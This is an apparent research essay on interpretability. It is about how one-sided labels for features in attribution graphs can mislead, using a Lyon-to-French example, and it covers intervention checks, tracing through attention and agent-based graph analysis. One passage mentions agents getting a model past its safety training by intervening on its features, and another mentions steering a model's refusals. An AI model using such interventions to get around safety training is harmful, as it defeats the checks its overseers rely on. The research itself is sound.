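| "France" | "Lyon" | Mentions of French cities and presidents | Activates "say French"; most promotes "Paris" |
| "language" | "language" | The word "language", mostly in text about programming | Activates "say a language"; most promotes "syntax" |
| "say a language" | "is" | Words just before the name of a language | Activates "say French"; promotes names of languages |
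| "say French" | "is" | Articles about Quebec and Senegal, just before "French" | Raises the logit of "French" |
| "suppress French" | "is" | The same articles, just before "French" | Lowers the logit of "French" |

The names in the first column are based on both sides. They describe one path from Lyon to France and another from the word "language" to the kind of answer needed. Both paths activate "say French", and another feature slightly suppresses the answer.

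Someone who reads only the passages might call the last two features "Quebec and Senegal" and the "language" feature "programming languages". With those labels, the model would wrongly appear to place Lyon in France, recall other French-speaking places, and use them to work out the answer.

Someone who reads only the promoted tokens would label the "France" feature "say Paris" and the "Lyon" feature "say 'nais'". Under these labels, the graph appears to show the model first promoting "Paris" and then switching to "French", and nothing in it seems to identify the country.

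The edges are the same in all three accounts.

### A promoter read as recognition

The step through Quebec and Senegal appears because a "say X" feature was named after a subject. A late feature can be active wherever a particular word is likely to come next, so the passages that activate it most strongly are about the subjects people discuss when they use that word. Naming the feature after those subjects makes the last step of producing the answer look like an extra inference.

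A feature in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph could easily have caused this error, because it activates on the names of states but promotes forms of "governor".

A researcher can check a label by following the feature's incoming edges back to the prompt. A feature that recognizes Quebec needs input related to Quebec, and the Lyon prompt has none. The researcher can then raise the feature's activation in a neutral sentence. If the feature detects Quebec, the model should start writing about Quebec, whereas a "say French" feature should make it output "French" immediately. Related prompts can also show that a label is too simple, as they did for the feature that seemed to detect "is" but peaked before "capital".

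### A detector read as an intention to speak

The "say Paris" label is wrong in the opposite way. The "France" feature's decoder may somewhat resemble the vector for "Paris", and the software will list "Paris" even if the feature acts almost entirely through later features. Labels based on the tokens that come next carry the same risk. Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature this way, and Neuronpedia's "say number 8" label rests on the same kind of evidence.

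We can test the "say Paris" label by changing the question in the prompt. If the feature represents France, increasing its activation should promote "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital and "euro" when it asks for the currency. A true "say Paris" feature would promote "Paris" in both cases.

Patel and colleagues found a harder case when they ran their pipeline on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Gemma-2-2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning.

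The features may reflect a plan to write "River", but highways often follow rivers, so the features could instead represent the likely setting. That would help the model choose "Fork" without any plan to write "River".

To test this, a researcher could suppress the river features at "North" and let the model finish the sentence. If the model still wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", that would count against the planning reading, but a different ending would fit either reading.

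### A concept merged with the word for it

"France" and "say French" look similar enough to go into one supernode called "French". The chain then runs from Lyon to French to the answer. The same chain would also describe a model that had memorized which language people speak in Lyon and never represented the country, so merging the two hides the step through France, which a reader most wants to find.

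The rule that Patel and colleagues used to score intermediate steps doesn't distinguish "Texas" from "say Texas". Human annotators also group features too broadly. For the prompt "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", whose answer is "English", the pipeline separated countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, while the annotators used broader groups. On one of two prompts asking for the season after spring, the pipeline found a "say summer" group where the annotators had a general group for seasons and times of year.

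Two features can belong in the same supernode even if an edge connects them. Ameisen and colleagues generally want a supernode's members to promote each other, as several Copenhagen features in successive layers might. The features' edges to and from the rest of the graph are better evidence of whether to separate them. In the Lyon graph, "say a language" activates "say French" but not "France", so "say French" and "France" play different roles.

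An intervention can confirm that the country and the word are separate steps. Replacing the "France" feature with a "Brazil" feature should activate "say Portuguese" without anyone changing the output features directly.

A step can also be missing for reasons other than merging. On "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the pipeline found a Vermont group when it used transcoder features but not when it used the model's own MLP neurons. Across 100 such graphs, it placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in groups, compared with 21.6% of the neurons. Both kinds of graph describe the same model, so the missing group doesn't show that the model skipped Vermont.

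### Promoters merged with suppressors

"Say French" and "suppress French" are active in the same articles, so someone labeling features only from the passages would give them the same label and probably put them in one supernode. Their effects would largely cancel out, like those of features B and C in the earlier example, and the labeler might leave the group out of the diagram as unimportant. Removing the whole group would barely move the logit, which would seem to confirm that the group is unimportant.

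Automatic grouping can make the same mistake, as the simpler clustering methods compared in *ADAG* did.

A simple check is to list each member's edge to the output, with its sign, before adding the edges up. If the signs differ, the next step is to switch the members off one at a time. Switching off only "say French" should make "French" less likely, and switching off only "suppress French" should make it more likely. These individual interventions matter more for features that act through later layers, since they may have no direct edge to the output.

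### A label that is true elsewhere

The label "programming languages" fairly summarizes the passages that most activate the "language" feature. But it is wrong for the Lyon prompt, where the feature responds to the word "language" and helps prepare the model to name a language. A reader who trusts the label might conclude that the model partly misread the question.

Patel and colleagues found a real counterpart in the Dallas graph, a feature labeled "capital (economics)" whose passages concern loans and capital markets. They instruct GPT-5 mini to put features for unwanted senses of a word into a group such as "capital (general)". The broader name avoids a misleading reference to finance, but it doesn't show whether the feature helps the model find a capital city.

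Sometimes a feature responds more strongly to an unrelated meaning than to the one that matters to the prompt. In their "Michael Jordan" supernode, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They accept such a feature when one of its meanings matters to the prompt. More generally, they say their interpretations are usually "much too coarse to account for their precise activation profiles".

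One can check a label of this kind by comparing the feature's activation on the traced prompt with its peak, then looking at which later features it affects on that prompt. An intervention on the same prompt can test whether the feature contributes. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, labels based on a large body of text are often never tested this way.

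Labels based only on a feature's output can mislead in the same way. In the introspection study, "say Yes" may have accurately described the features that promoted "Yes", but resetting those features made no meaningful difference to whether the model reported an injected thought.

Labels inferred from weights alone can be irrelevant on every prompt, as the unrelated connections of the "say a game name" feature suggest. A label for the "France" feature based on its strongest connections could therefore name a step that the model doesn't take on any prompt. To study such misleading weights, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) and scored each weight by how much it affected the output and whether it helped.

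### Effects through attention

Even correct input and output labels don't capture every way a feature can matter. A feature can also change which earlier token an attention head attends to, but an ordinary attribution graph leaves out this effect because it holds attention patterns fixed.

Suppose the invented prompt were longer: "Ana lives in Porto and Luc lives in Lyon. The language spoken in Luc's country is". The graph would show information moving from "Lyon" to the final position, but not why the model took it from "Lyon" instead of "Porto". A feature for "Luc" might be essential to selecting "Lyon" but have such weak edges that pruning removes it.

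Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out how to trace these effects. An attention head compares a query, computed at the position that receives information, with a key, computed at each position it could take information from. The comparison gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into the attention pattern. Before the softmax, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

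attention score = sum of a(i) × a(j) × v(i)ᵀ W v(j), plus bias and error terms

Here i is a feature at the query position and j is a feature at the key position. Their activations are a(i) and a(j), their vectors are v(i) and v(j), and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. In the Porto example, a large term might pair "Luc" at the query position with "where Luc lives" at "Lyon".

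The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. Between distant layers, information can take an enormous number of routes through successive heads. To avoid tracing these routes, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, whereas with transcoders they are.

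With this method they returned to prompts that their earlier graphs had left unexplained:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that "Sally" features activated "say Sally". The new analysis found heads that look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted generic names instead.
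- Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). Certain heads convert "small" into "large", and features for "opposite" help direct their attention. Inhibiting those features made the model offer words closer to "small", such as "faible" (weak).
- On the multiple-choice question about World War II, the heads attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option.

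An instructive case for labeling is a yes-or-no question about a banana's color. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the color and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Broadly similar features on "banana" helped activate a "plausible properties" feature in the "yellow" version and a "discordant statements" feature in the "red" version. The versions differed mainly in which attention heads carried the information. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't.

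Someone with perfect labels for "banana", "yellow" and "plausible properties" might well have assumed that the missing step was recalling a color. Adding "red" and suppressing "yellow" on the query side switched the heads' attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

The method doesn't fully explain why a head attends to one token over the others, because each token's share of attention depends on all the others and a person still has to find the important negative effects. Error nodes also hid much of how the "correct answer" features arise. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a LessWrong post, nuppal (2026) takes another approach, training separate transcoders for queries and keys in GPT-2.

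The gap matters more for some behaviors than for others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. Freezing every attention score during steering reduced the steering's performance by only about 8.75% across two model families. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on changing where the model attends, whereas the Aunt Sally example depends on that almost entirely.

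Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the suppression succeeds, the "can't answer" features are inactive and don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

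### When software follows the labels

Software that reads only labels can't open a feature to check its label, as a person can, and each label it accepts affects what it looks at next.

Suppose a program traces the Lyon graph backward from "French" and reaches a feature labeled "Quebec and Senegal". It may then look for nodes about Canada or Africa and ignore "say a language" because that label no longer seems relevant. If it also finds a feature labeled "programming languages", it may look for a connection between the two misleading labels. An early mistake changes how the program interprets later labels, so the errors aren't independent.

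Even if labeling errors were independent and each label had an 80% chance of being right, all four labels on a four-feature path would be right only about 41% of the time.

Searching for surprising graphs may favor those with bad labels. In the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-5.4 scored each graph using the names of its groups and a sample of feature descriptions. It gave high scores to graphs with a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the scores to choose 10 graphs for review and found two of them interesting. A false "Quebec and Senegal" step would count as both hidden and unexpected, so it could raise a graph's score. Human review is therefore needed to catch false steps in the graphs that score well.

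*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) takes automation further by using several AI agents to answer questions about a model in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents move through the attribution graph over several steps and can use tools, including one that changes the activations of transcoder features. They need no extra training, because a prompt and a set of tools define each task.

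The researchers tested the system on three tasks:

- finding spurious features in the circuits behind a probe's predictions
- discovering what a model knows after fine-tuning has taught it to keep a word secret
- getting a model past its safety training by intervening on its features

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed task-specific methods that didn't use the graph. This is good evidence that agents can get useful information from attribution graphs, but weaker evidence that the agents describe the steps correctly.

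An agent can complete each task despite a different kind of labeling error. When it is looking for a secret word, it doesn't matter much whether a feature detects the word or promotes it, since either label reveals the word. Finding a spurious feature depends mainly on knowing what activates it, so an error about its output may do little harm. In the third task, an intervention can succeed even if the agent is wrong about why it works.

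A more direct test would give the same agents three versions of one graph, with two-sided, input-only and output-only labels. Some questions should have answers that depend on the order of the steps, such as whether the model identified France before it promoted "French".

### When imperfect labels are good enough

Ameisen and colleagues defend rough labels on practical grounds. They found significant structure even with imperfect labels, and they use graphs mainly to suggest hypotheses about small parts of a computation, such as one feature activating another that makes a token more likely. Patel and colleagues also treat circuit tracing as a source of hypotheses.

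This defense works well when the error doesn't change a feature's role. Calling the "Lyon" feature "cities in eastern France" would be imprecise, but the path to France would still make sense. The same applies to a supernode whose members differ in ways that don't matter for the prompt.

A one-sided label also works when a later experiment can distinguish it from the competing label. For example, "Quebec and Senegal" and "say French" predict different text when someone increases the feature's activation in a neutral sentence. Removing the feature wouldn't show which label is right, because both predict that "French" will become less likely.

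A rough account may also be enough for the purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The defense is weakest when a label hides a step. A researcher can test a false extra step. But if the "France" features are inside a group labeled "French", the researcher sees no reason in the graph to try replacing France with Brazil, and may never run the experiment that would reveal the mistake.
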